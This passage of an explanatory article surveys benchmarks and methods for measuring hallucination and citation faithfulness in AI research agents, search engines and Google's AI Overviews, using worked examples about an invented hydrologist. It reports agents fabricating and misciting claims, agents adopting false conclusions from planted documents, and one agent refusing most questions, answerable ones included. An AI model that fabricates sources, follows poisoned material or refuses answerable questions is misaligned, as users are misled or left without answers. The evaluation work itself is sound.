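so a lower score is better. Suppose an agent writes a cited report on Ilse Varnholt, the invented hydrologist, after retrieving her biography and a staff page from her institute.

| Claim | Cited document | First round | Second round | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She joined the institute in 2019 | Staff page | The page gives the date | Not needed | Supported |
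| She led the Tarrow river survey | Staff page | The page doesn't mention it | The biography does | Miscitation |
| She ran a dam project in Peru | Biography | No support | No support | Fabrication |

The score is 2/3, and each kind of error contributes one third. A check that looked only at the cited page would treat both errors alike, but an editor would correct the link for the survey and delete the dam project.

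The wider search in the second round can misclassify an error. Suppose the report also says Varnholt has a doctorate from Leeds and cites her biography, and the agent had retrieved a page about the chemist of the same name. The second round could find the degree on the chemist's page and record a miscitation, when the report has in fact given Varnholt the chemist's degree. If the report cited the chemist's page, the claim could pass in the first round.

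Errors like this can be common. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) hand-labelled 256 numerical claims from papers written by AI agents that run their own experiments. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. A test that only looked for the value somewhere in the files accepted 87% to 95% of these misplaced numbers. DeepHalluBench's judge also reads the surrounding passage, so it should do better, but its validation doesn't test such cases separately.

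The checker counts unverifiable claims as fabricated, even if they are true. But the judge's instructions are to choose "supported" when in doubt, which lowers the fabrication rate. A supported claim can still be false. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) planted misleading documents among the material that agents retrieved, and the agents sometimes adopted the false conclusions.

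### Evidence the agent left unused

An agent can also mislead by leaving out the best of what it found. To measure this, Zhan and colleagues group retrieved passages by topic and rank the groups by relevance to the sub-queries. A group counts as used if at least one of its passages supported a claim. Each ignored group adds a penalty of

size × (number of lower-ranked groups the agent used) / rank.

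The penalty is therefore largest when the agent ignores a large, highly relevant group while using less relevant ones. The score is the total penalty divided by an estimate of the worst possible penalty, in which the agent ignores the top groups and uses only the bottom ones.

Suppose four groups, ranked 1 to 4, contain 3, 2, 1 and 2 passages, and the agent uses groups 1 and 3. Group 2 adds 2 × 1 / 2 = 1 to the penalty, because the agent used one group below it. Group 4 adds nothing, because no group is below it. If the agent had instead ignored groups 1 and 2 and used the other two, the penalty would have been 3 × 2 / 1 + 2 × 2 / 2 = 8, and the score 1/8.

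The measure is close to recall, except that no person has marked which facts the report should contain. It also favours agents that read little, since they retrieve less that the report could leave out. The open-source agent from Salesforce had by far the lowest score, 0.10, and the researchers think its narrower searches are a plausible reason.

They also conclude that agents prefer repeated information to rarer information of equal relevance. Among the most relevant quarter of groups, agents ignored 83.6% of the small ones and 74.4% of the large ones. But a group counts as ignored only if the agent ignores every passage in it, so large groups have more chances to count as used. This rule could produce the gap without any such preference. For example, if an agent ignores each passage 83.6% of the time, independently of the others, it will ignore both passages of a pair only 69.9% of the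 time (0.836 × 0.836).

### How well the checker works

The claim checker gave the right verdict 95.2% of the time on FEVER, a collection of claims about Wikipedia, and 87.3% of the time on SciFact-Open, which contains scientific claims. There were only two possible verdicts, because the researchers merged "refuted" with "not enough information". They had also used FEVER to choose the length of the passages and the threshold for matching them, and the small model was trained partly on FEVER data, so the SciFact-Open figure is probably the better guide to accuracy on unfamiliar material.

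Neither collection tests the splitting, the parsing or the checks on plans. To check these steps, two annotators reviewed 20 full runs, about 8,800 units in all. Their agreement was 0.83, where 1 is perfect. They found discrepancies in 71% of the units in the first round. As the researchers revised the prompts, the share fell to about 46% in the second round and about 4% in the third. All three rounds used the same 20 runs, so the 4% shows how well the prompts fit those runs, and the share could be higher on new ones.

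### Results for six agents

To get hard queries, the researchers ran two open-source agents on candidates from three existing benchmarks, including BrowseComp and Mind2Web 2, and kept the 25 from each benchmark with the highest average hallucination scores. They added 25 questions with no answer. Their own checker did the scoring, so the selection also favours queries on which it wrongly reports hallucinations.

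| Agent | Fabricated claims | Miscited claims | Both | Conditions ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 22.0% | 18.8% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 22.1% | 4.2% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 22.0% | 18.4% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 22.8% | 10.5% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 27.7% | Not visible |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 32.0% | 28.5% |

Four of the agents have almost the same combined rate, but they made different kinds of errors. About two thirds of OpenAI's ungrounded claims were fabrications, compared with fewer than half of Perplexity's. Salesforce fabricated less than most but had the worst combined rate because it often cited the wrong document. A reader who can search the retrieved documents could correct many of Salesforce's errors, but not most of OpenAI's.

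Small differences in the table don't justify a ranking. The rates combine claims from the notes and the report, and the products display different amounts of their notes. The queries also make the rates a poor estimate of what an ordinary user would see. The agents date from 2025, and their makers have since replaced the models behind them.

A stronger model doesn't necessarily remove every weakness. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in the Salesforce agent and ran 20 queries, the share of propagated errors that came late in the run barely changed (43.4% and 42.7%), and the agent favoured what it had found early about as much as before. The researchers don't report whether it fabricated less.

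### Questions with no answer

Fifty of the queries ask for one short answer, and half of these come from BrowseComp. For the other half, the researchers altered one detail of a solvable question so that no answer fits. One changes the number of stone foundations recorded in a site survey from five to fifty. Another changes the age of a child who testified at a trial to between one and two years old. The only correct response to an altered question is to say that it has no answer, which the researchers spent about half an hour per question confirming.

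The table converts the published rates into counts. Refusals on answerable questions are each agent's total refusals minus its refusals on unanswerable ones.

| Agent | Right answers to 25 answerable questions | Refusals on 25 unanswerable questions | Refusals on 25 answerable questions | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0.40 |
| Qwen | 0 | 18 | 12 | 0.36 |
| OpenAI | 7 | 7 | 4 | 0.28 |
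| Perplexity | 4 | 8 | 13 | 0.24 |
| Grok | 6 | 2 | 3 | 0.16 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 7 | 0.06 |

Salesforce has the highest accuracy, (0 + 20)/50 = 0.40, although it answered no questions correctly and scored only by refusing unanswerable ones. It refused 80% of both the answerable and the unanswerable questions, so a user can't infer from a refusal whether an answer exists. A program that refused every question would score 25/50 = 0.50, higher than all six agents.

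The ranking depends on the share of unanswerable questions in the benchmark. If that share is u, Salesforce scores 0.8u, since it earns points only on those questions, while OpenAI scores 0.28 whatever the share. Salesforce therefore scores higher only if u is above 0.35. On BrowseComp, where every question has an answer, it would score zero. Accuracy rewards guessing on a test like BrowseComp, but on this benchmark it also rewards giving up. Reporting scores and refusals separately for answerable and unanswerable questions avoids both problems.

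Only OpenAI and Qwen refused unanswerable questions more often than answerable ones. Perplexity refused more answerable questions than unanswerable ones, although Zhan and colleagues single out OpenAI and Perplexity as the only agents able to tell the two kinds apart. These counts could be off by a few, because each agent attempted every question twice and got credit if either attempt was right. The two attempts differed on at most three questions per agent.

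Salesforce's score of zero on the answerable questions may reflect weak searching more than excessive caution. The altered questions also have a weakness, because the remaining clues may still point to the original answer. An agent that named the survey and pointed out that it recorded five foundations would help the user, but a strict grader would presumably mark the answer wrong.

### Finding the step where an error began

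To prevent a false claim, a developer needs to know where in the run it arose. For the 50 short-answer queries, a language model looked for the earliest uncorrected error that led to each failure. For most agents, that error was often a fabricated claim in the notes. But a language model may not reliably identify where an error began.

*AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests that ability directly. It uses 693 runs from seven agent systems, averaging 7.6 steps each and covering general knowledge, science, mathematics, general assistance and tool use. The final answer is wrong in 443 of them. The responsible step is the earliest one whose correction would have led to the right answer. For example, if step 1 mixes up three regions and step 2 passes the mix-up to a calculation, step 1 is responsible, even though the wrong number first appears later.

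Annotators identified the responsible step and sorted the errors into planning, retrieval, reasoning, human interaction and tool use. A retrieval error could be a poorly chosen query, a factually wrong document, or a summary that misrepresents what the agent found. Before discussion, the annotators agreed on the responsible step in 77.9% of cases, so the task is hard for people too.

The best of 13 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the step in 41.1% of the failed runs, compared with 8.7% for guessing. Tool use was hardest, and the five proprietary models averaged 11.6% on it. Longer runs were also harder: GPT-5 found the step in 40.3% of runs with up to five steps, but in 23.9% of those with eleven or more. When GPT-5 read the run one step at a time and stopped at the first error, its overall accuracy rose from 32.7% to 42.7%, but it used more than three times as many tokens (the units of text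 a model processes).

These figures probably understate what the models can do on ordinary runs, because Liu and colleagues first had four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge the candidate runs and dropped every run on which all four agreed. The model in DeepHalluBench had an easier task because it received a list of the errors already detected, but its account of where failures begin is still tentative.

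AgentHallu is also limited as a way to check claims because it counts a run as hallucinated only if the final answer is wrong. The Varnholt profile would not count, despite its three false claims, because it names the right employer. The annotators also relied on reading the run to judge what a correction would have changed. *Tracing the Cascade* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which one agent edits the suspected step and another resumes the run from there. This shows whether the answer changes, although an agent may take a different path on a second attempt for reasons unrelated to the edit.

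Newer models score higher on a different test. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted one error in each run and asked models to find the earliest faulty step. Gemini 3.1 Pro found it in 76% of the English runs and 55% of the Chinese ones, counting only runs it had already recognised as faulty. Because of that restriction, and because planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, these percentages don't show how much models have improved since AgentHallu.

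In multi-agent systems, the agent at fault is easier to identify than the exact step. On 58 failed runs, the best version of *FALAT* (2026), a method for tracing failures, identified the right agent 73.0% of the time and the right step 29.1% of the time.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, trace errors in cited research reports back to the agent that introduced them. They start from a faulty sentence and check whether the agent that wrote it was faithful to its inputs. If it was, they check the agent that supplied the input, and continue back until they find one that was not. In a test on 50 sentences, the method's verdict matched the human verdict 76% of the time.

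In Nvidia's AI-Q system, an agent called the researcher writes notes, and an orchestrator turns them into the report. The researcher made mistakes in 70.8% of its sampled sentences, compared with 30.9% for the orchestrator. Yet the orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports, because many of the researcher's faulty notes never reached the report. Most of these errors were citation errors, and about three in ten were hallucinations.

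Hirsch and colleagues then gave the orchestrator extracts from the original pages instead of the researcher's notes. The share of sentences supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7% across 50 questions. Each figure has a standard error of about 4 points, so the gain could be due to chance.

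## Citations that exist but do not support the claim

Users of a search agent usually see the citations in its answer but not the other documents it retrieved. A citation helps them only if the cited work exists and says what the answer claims. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, February 2026) tests models on both points. The benchmark has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, scientific research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming.

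Most of the legal questions come from an earlier study of AI tools for lawyers. The research questions were generated by a language model from paper abstracts, half from well-known papers (over 1,000 citations) and half from obscure ones (5 to 30 citations). After each opening question, another language model simulates the user and generates two follow-ups based on the conversation so far. Every question comes with an instruction to cite a source inline for each factual claim.

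### Existence and content

*Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*, the HalluHard project's website, shows one such conversation. The user asks what it means for a language model to hallucinate, then asks for a simple way to test for it. The model recommends SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions, and cites the 2024 paper that introduced it. It adds that the questions cover time-sensitive knowledge.

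The paper exists and the citation is accurate, so the claim passes the existence test, but it fails the content test because the paper requires questions whose answers don't change over time. A claim that fails either test counts as hallucinated. A correctness grader would probably have passed this answer, since SimpleQA is a reasonable recommendation, and so would a checker who only confirmed that the paper was real.

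The existence test requires every detail in the citation to match, and the judge rejected one real physics article because the citation gave its last page as 644 instead of 645. The content test requires the source to support the whole claim. A citation that fails the existence test also fails the content test, because the judge has no verified source to read. Proving that a work doesn't exist is harder than confirming that one does, and the judge sometimes rejected real court decisions because its searches didn't find enough evidence.

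The benchmark counts a true claim as hallucinated if the cited work doesn't contain it. Unlike DeepHalluBench, it therefore doesn't separate miscitations from fabrications.

Programming answers rarely cite anything, so a model with web search instead checks them for packages and functions that don't exist, such as a `read_jsonl` function in the data-analysis library pandas. If it finds one such error, the whole answer counts as hallucinated.

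### How the judge reads a source

For the other three subjects, the judge works in four stages.

1. A language model extracts the claims that come with a citation. It skips uncited statements and expressions of uncertainty, so an invention without a citation doesn't affect the score.

2. For each claim, a planning model writes search queries. Each search returns five candidate sources, from which the planner typically picks up to two web pages and one PDF to fetch in full. It stops when it has enough evidence, or after five searches.

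3. The judge cuts the fetched texts into blocks and keeps those most similar to the claim, up to about 1,500 words.

4. GPT-5-mini compares the claim with these blocks and gives separate verdicts on existence and content. If it can't decide, a model that can search the web for itself takes over.

Most earlier studies of long answers used SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), a 2024 method. SAFE splits an answer into claims and runs five searches for each, but it reads only the search-result snippets, which may leave out a table, footnote or condition needed to judge the claim. It can therefore reject a claim that the full page supports, or accept a false one because an ambiguous phrase seems to confirm it.

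One answer in the tests cited a review article about leptoquarks, which are hypothetical particles, to support a claim about their effect on a rare particle decay. The snippets showed only that the review was about leptoquarks in general, so SAFE rejected the claim. HalluHard's judge opened the article and found that it discussed that decay.

Missing context of this kind explained about half of the cases in which HalluHard's judge was right about content and SAFE was wrong. The rest came from differences in how closely each judge required the wording to match. Reading full texts is therefore only part of the advantage. HalluHard's judge can also miss evidence, because it receives at most 1,500 words of a document that may be very long.

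### Agreement with human labels

To test the judge, two postgraduate students labelled just over 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. This took about ten hours because they first had to understand the cited papers.

| Comparison | Agreement on existence | Agreement on content |
|---|---|---|
| One student and the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge and the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
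| An OpenAI model with web search and the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE and the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

On content, HalluHard's judge leads SAFE by 6.1 points, or about seven claims. All the claims come from ten answers in one field, so a different ten could easily narrow or widen the gap. The judge costs about a third as much to run as the OpenAI model with web search.

Most disagreements about content concern how literally a source must support a claim. One answer cited the psychologist Carol Dweck's book on mindset for advice about helping physics students, and added sample questions a teacher could ask. HalluHard's judge rejected the claim because the questions weren't in the book. The OpenAI model accepted them as illustrations of Dweck's advice, and the students agreed with the model.

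The judge can also be too lenient. In a separate check of 100 legal claims, it accepted a general rule about puns in trademarks that an answer had drawn from a court decision on the name "Fish-Fri". The human annotator found no such rule in the decision. The annotator agreed with the judge 94% of the time on existence and 86% of the time on content. These rates may be higher than if the annotator had labelled the claims without seeing the judge's verdicts.

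A judge that differs from people on about one content verdict in eight can still give a fair average if its errors run in both directions, but it is less suitable for deciding whether a particular citation is sound.

### Rates with and without web search

Fan and colleagues tested 17 configurations of models from the GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5, Gemini 3, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.7 families. Only two could search the web. The researchers left out Gemini with web search because its search tool returned links that the judge couldn't open. The table gives the hallucination rates for the two models tested both with and without web search.

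| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, no search | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

The rates for law, research and medicine are shares of claims, with up to five claims sampled per answer. The programming rate is a share of answers, so the average combines two units. Search helped both models greatly in research and medicine, but it didn't help GPT-5.2 in law or Opus 4.5 in programming, where the rates rose slightly.

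These models came out between August and December 2025, and several newer generations have followed. Without search or extended reasoning, the average rate fell from 71.8% for GPT-5 to 58.8% for GPT-5.2, so today's models would probably do even better.

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report separate failure rates for existence and content. Since a citation that fails on existence also fails on content, subtracting the existence failure rate from the content failure rate gives the share of claims that cite a real work that doesn't support them.

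| Model | Existence failures | Content failures | Real work, unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, no search | 28.1% | 73.8% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 45.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 83.9% | 45.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 22.5% |

With search, both models nearly stopped citing works that failed the existence test. The share of all GPT-5.2 claims that misreported a real work hardly changed. But more of its citations were now real, so among claims with a real source, the share unsupported fell from about 64% to 48%. For Opus 4.5, it fell from about 74% to 24%.

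Part of the remaining problem is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results, so they could find a paper's title and abstract but not check its details. Claude also cited encyclopedic pages more often than GPT, which cited research papers more often. Some of Opus 4.5's lead may therefore come from choosing sources that are easier to read. A specialist might prefer the research papers despite the higher error rate.

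### Why later answers are worse

In law, research and medicine, the hallucination rate rose as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues argue that a model builds on its own mistakes, since it sees the whole conversation each time it answers. They found that models later repeated some of the false references from their first answers to research questions. GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning repeated 34 of 166 (20%), and DeepSeek's reasoning model repeated 16 of 433 (4%).

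Most false references weren't repeated, so copying can explain only part of the rise. A model might also build on a false statement without repeating its citation, or the follow-up questions might be harder. Rerunning the later questions with the earlier errors corrected would help separate these explanations. In programming, the rate fell over the conversation. The researchers attribute this to narrower requests, with users first asking for a whole program and later asking for a fix to one function.

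More reasoning didn't reliably help either. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% at every setting. With more effort, both models cited more works and made more claims, which gave them more opportunities for error.

A further experiment used 350 short questions, some about invented papers and artworks and others about real but obscure ones. The models declined to answer more often when the item was invented, and struggled more when it was real. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model has seen just enough about an obscure work to prompt a guess. If so, asking about a real but little-known source is particularly risky.

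### Google's AI Overviews

HalluHard's questions are meant to be difficult, so its rates don't indicate how often ordinary users see unsupported claims. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, are probably the most widely seen product of this kind. Google says that because they draw on search results, they generally don't hallucinate the way other language model products do.

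Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, tested that statement by entering 55,393 trending searches from the United States between March 13 and April 21, 2026. Google returned an overview for 7,583 of them. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each claim with all the pages its overview cited.

| Label | What the cited pages contain | Share of claims |
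|---|---|---|
| Clear | Direct support for the claim | 84.6% |
| Vague | Broader or indirect support | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | Statements that conflict with each other | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A contradiction of the claim | 2.7% |
| Omitted | Nothing about the claim | 7.0% |

The last three labels add up to 11.0%, or about one claim in nine. "Omitted" here means that the pages don't mention the claim, so it is unverifiable, not that the answer left out a fact. One overview said that Coachella tickets were available on the site AXS, which may well be true, but none of its sources mentioned it. Another said that the Artemis II spacecraft orbits the Moon, although a cited page said that it would loop around without entering orbit.

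The 11.0% rate depends on which pages the researchers could read. They didn't collect pages from Facebook, YouTube and other social platforms, which made up 14.2% of the citations. If those pages supported every contradicted or unmentioned claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would drop to about 5.3%. But their support wouldn't remove a contradiction on another cited page, so if they supported only the unmentioned claims, the rate would be about 6.7%.

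Timing also distorted some results. Only 48% of claims in the climate category were supported, mainly because many of those searches were for weather forecasts. The researchers saved the cited pages later, often after hours or days, and by then the pages had changed, so a temperature that was right when Google showed it could look wrong.

There may be errors in the other direction too. Two annotators checked 100 of the model's verdicts, 20 for each label, and disagreed with two, both of which were too generous. But the annotators used the same saved pages as the model, so they couldn't have caught a verdict that was wrong because a page was missing or had changed.

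Support was highest for health, at 94.8% of claims, but health answers can still leave out important information. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) cites an audit of answers about baby care and pregnancy in which the vast majority of overviews lacked basic medical safeguards. The paper therefore checks citations and also grades medical overviews against physician-written criteria for accuracy and completeness.

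Xu and colleagues found little relationship between the credibility of the cited sites and whether the overview reported them faithfully, so choosing better websites wouldn't solve the problem by itself.

### More accurate answers with weaker support

The AI company Oumi scored the same overviews for both accuracy and support. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *New Study Points to Holes In AI Overviews* (2026), Oumi analyzed 4,326 overviews and found that 85% were accurate when Google used Gemini 2 and 91% were accurate after the change to Gemini 3.

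While accuracy rose, The Decoder reports that the share of correct answers not fully supported by the linked pages also rose, from 37% with Gemini 2 to 56% with Gemini 3. Multiplying these figures by each model's accuracy rate gives the share of all overviews that were correct but not fully supported.

| Overview | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and fully supported | 54% | 40% |
| Correct but not fully supported | 31% | 51% |
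| Wrong | 15% | 9% |

Correctness grading would show only the improvement from 85% to 91%, but the share of overviews that were both correct and verifiable from their links fell by about 14 points. Gemini 3 is better for users who never open the links, but users who need to verify an answer before relying on it have to do more searching than before.

TechSpot reports that Google called the test flawed and said it didn't reflect how people really search. AI tools also judged the answers, and Google can produce a different overview when a search is repeated seconds later. Such random variation is unlikely to explain a 19-point rise across thousands of overviews, but a change in how the judge treated longer or differently worded answers might.

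Oumi found unsupported facts in about half of all overviews, while Xu and colleagues found that 11.0% of claims lacked proper support. The figures differ largely because Oumi's is a share of overviews rather than claims. Overviews in Xu and colleagues' data contain about 13 claims on average, so 58.1% of them had at least one claim without proper support. That share would be about 78% if unsupported claims were spread at random, so these claims tend to cluster in the same overviews.

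### One answer, four rates

In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) audited AI search engines and deep research products with eight measures covering the text, the sources and the citations. For each answer, they mark which sources each statement cites in one grid and which sources support it in another. Comparing the grids gives citation accuracy, the share of citations that point to a supporting source.

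Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across the systems. The deep research modes were less overconfident than ordinary search modes, and some cited their sources thoroughly, but they still made many unsupported statements and gave one-sided answers on debated topics.

An accuracy of 40% doesn't mean that 60% of the claims lack support, since one claim may have several citations. Suppose an agent is asked where Ilse Varnholt works and makes three claims in its answer. It says that she works at the Lowmark Water Institute, citing her staff page and her biography, which both support the claim. It says that she led the Tarrow river survey, citing the staff page, although only the biography mentions the survey. It also says that she ran a dam project in Peru, citing the biography, which contradicts this.

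| Rule | What the checker counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HalluHard | Claims that their own citations fail to support | 2 of 3 |
| Xu and colleagues | Claims that no cited page supports | 1 of 3 |
| DeepTRACE | Citations that support their claim | 2 of 4 |
| Oumi | Correct answers that the linked pages don't fully support | 1 of 1 |

The rules also differ in strictness. Xu and colleagues allow indirect support. For example, they accepted a claim that the 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m., although a cited page gave that time only for the previous year's ceremony. The same claim would probably fail HalluHard's content test.

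The questions differ even more than the rules. HalluHard's questions cover specialised subjects, including obscure papers, while more than half of the searches in the overviews study were about sports. So the rates of 30% for Opus 4.5 and 11% for Google's overviews don't show that Google's system is more faithful to its sources. To find out, researchers would have to give both systems the same questions and judge the answers by the same rule.

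## Verification questions: testing an answer by asking about it

Most of the checks described so far start from the claims in an answer, so they reveal little about what the answer leaves out. A checker can write verification questions from either the answer or the annotated source. To find invented claims, the checker writes questions from the answer and looks them up in the source, where the information will be different or missing. The checker can also find omissions by writing questions from the source and seeing which ones the answer doesn't address.

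### The two directions

The table applies three questions in each direction to the profile of Ilse Varnholt, the invented hydrologist, and to her biography.

| Question made from | Question | Reply from the profile | Reply from the biography | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | What did Varnholt work on from 2015 to 2017? | A dam project in Peru | The Tarrow river survey | Contradicted |
| Profile | Who won the Hallin Medal? | Varnholt | Jonas Reth | Contradicted |
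| Profile | Where did Varnholt teach in 2022? | Lisbon | None | Unverifiable |
| Biography | Which national commission is Varnholt on? | None | The flood commission | Omission |
| Biography | Where did Varnholt take her doctorate? | Leeds | Graz | False claim and omission |
| Biography | When did Varnholt join her institute? | 2019 | 2019 | Agreement |

Questions written from either text would cover the doctorate, because both mention it. But Peru appears only in the profile and the flood commission only in the biography, so a checker who writes questions from just one text will miss one of them.

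### Scoring summaries with questions

The method comes from research on automatic summaries of news articles, where the article is the source. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, introduced a measure called QAGS, which makes its questions from the summary only. One model picks out names and noun phrases in the summary and writes questions that they answer. Another model answers 20 of these questions twice, once from the article and once from the summary. The score is

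sum of F1(answer from the article, answer from the summary) / number of questions,

where F1 measures how many words the two answers share, from 0 for none to 1 for identical answers.

In one example, the article named a knife attacker as Usman Khan, but the summary called him Faisal Khan. The answers share one of their two words, so F1 gives the wrong name a score of 0.5. Another question was where researchers had found some mummified birds. The answers "six separate catacombs" and "ancient Egypt" were both right, but they scored 0 because they share no words.

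Wang and colleagues compared QAGS with human judgments of whether each summary was faithful to its article. On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, the correlation was 0.55, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none. The best older measure, which counts words shared with a reference summary, reached 0.30. On a set of shorter, more freely worded summaries, the figures were only 0.17 and 0.13. The most common fault was wrong answers from the question-answering model. In a sample of 400 questions, it answered 32.5% wrongly when using the article, but only 1.75% when using the much shorter summary. Today's models answer such questions far more accurately, but researchers still use the human-labelled summaries as test data, for example in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026).

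QAGS gives no penalty for omissions. Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, added questions made from the article. Their precision score works like QAGS, and their recall score is

sum of (weight × probability that the summary answers the question) / sum of weights.

Each question's weight is the estimated probability that the question is important. A model learned to estimate this probability from the facts that human editors kept in their summaries. The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

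One of the articles was about a guard who slipped at Buckingham Palace. One summary places the ceremony at St James's Palace, and another gives no location. Comparing each summary's answer to "Where did the ceremony take place?" with the article's answer would separate the invented fact from the missing one. The recall formula only estimates whether the summary contains an answer, so St James's Palace counts as covering the location. Scialom and colleagues chose this rule because matching words would reject "ACL" as an answer when the article has "Association for Computational Linguistics", and they acknowledge that it lets wrong answers through. In the Varnholt profile, the doctorate from Leeds would count as covering the doctorate from Graz, and with equal weights recall would rise from 6/8 to 7/8.

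The table shows how well several versions agreed with human ratings of one large set of summaries. Consistency is the share of a summary's facts that match the article, and relevance is how well the summary keeps to the important information.

| Measure | Correlation with consistency | Correlation with relevance |
|---|---|---|
| QuestEval, questions from the summary only | 0.465 | 0.222 |
| QuestEval, questions from the article only | 0.305 | 0.376 |
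| QuestEval, both directions | 0.420 | 0.392 |
| QAGS, as rebuilt by Scialom and colleagues | 0.204 | 0.091 |

Each direction does best at its intended task, and adding the article's questions makes the measure slightly worse at detecting unfaithful summaries. QAGS also does much worse here than in its own tests, even though the summaries come from the same news sites, so its agreement with people depends heavily on which summaries they rate.

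Merging the two scores also hides what is wrong with a profile. A profile with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5 gets 0.64, and so does one with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.9. The first is mainly incomplete, but half the claims in the second lack support. A user who relies on the profile needs to see both scores.

### A model that questions its own draft

QAGS and QuestEval grade a finished text, whereas *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) uses questions to correct one. The same model carries out all four steps of the method without using any documents.

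1. The model drafts an answer. Asked for politicians born in New York City, it lists Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg, among others.

2. It plans verification questions from the draft, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"

3. It answers the questions, in the better versions without seeing the draft. It places Clinton's birth in Chicago, Trump's in Queens and Bloomberg's in Boston.

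4. It revises the draft and removes Clinton and Bloomberg.

The method works because a model often gets a fact right when asked about it alone but wrong in a long answer. On questions like the one about politicians, about 17% of the names in the drafts were correct, but the model answered about 70% of the verification questions correctly.

The experiments used Llama 65B, a model from 2023, so the scores are dated. On lists of people by profession and birthplace, precision rose from 17% to 36%. Wrong names fell from 2.95 to 0.68 per list, but correct names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. That is a loss of about a third of the correct names, though Dhuliawala and colleagues call it relatively small.

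Biographies improved with a smaller loss of supported claims. Their FActScore (the share of claims that Wikipedia supports) rose from 55.9% to 71.4%, while the number of claims per biography fell from 16.6 to 12.3. These figures imply that supported claims per biography fell from roughly 9.3 to 8.8, and unsupported ones from about 7.3 to 3.5. The scores came from a model that rated PerplexityAI about 10 points lower than human annotators had, so they aren't comparable with human scores.

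A model that can see its draft while answering verification questions tends to repeat the draft's mistakes. Biographies scored 60.8% when the model planned and answered the questions in one pass with the draft in view, and 63.7% when it answered each question separately without the draft. The larger gain, to 71.4%, came from adding a step in which the model compared each answer with the draft and marked whether they were consistent.

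The wording of the questions also mattered. On a harder set of list questions, when the model answered each verification question separately, precision was 22% with open questions such as "Where was he born?" and 19% with yes/no questions. That is a small gap on 55 test questions, but examples from ChatGPT show the same pattern. ChatGPT correctly answered July 29, 1957 when asked when the Japanese politician Fumio Kishida was born, but said yes when asked whether he was born on July 27. It also agreed that John F. Kennedy Jr. was born in Boston, then named a hospital in Washington as his birthplace in the same reply.

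### Answers from memory and answers from documents

Hiding the draft stops a model from copying its error, but the model may still make the error again. If it learned to confuse two people called Ilse Varnholt during training, it will probably answer "Leeds" both in the draft and when asked about the doctorate alone. The two answers then agree, so the check seems to confirm the claim. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) makes the same objection to Chain-of-Verification, particularly for specialised fields such as engineering.

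When the replies come from an annotated source, they no longer depend on what the model remembers. If the biography gives Graz, the reply is Graz, even if the model would often have said Leeds. The source may also not contain an answer, which is useful information that a model working from memory rarely provides. But the check can fail if the source is misread or has gaps.

A checker can fill such gaps by searching the web. *SAGE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2025; published at ACL 2026) describes a judge that does this for short answers. The judge writes its first query from the user's question alone, without assuming that the answer is right. It reads up to three search-result snippets, summarises them, and notes whether they support the answer and what is still missing. It uses that note to write the next query. After three rounds, it marks the answer true or false.

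The table shows how closely GPT-4o-mini, judging its own answers, agreed with the majority of three people, where 1 is perfect agreement. AmbigQA's questions are ambiguous, and HotpotQA's require combining facts.

| What the judge could use | AmbigQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| One search, snippets read directly | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| One round with summary and notes | 0.74 | 0.64 |
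| Three rounds | 0.91 | 0.70 |

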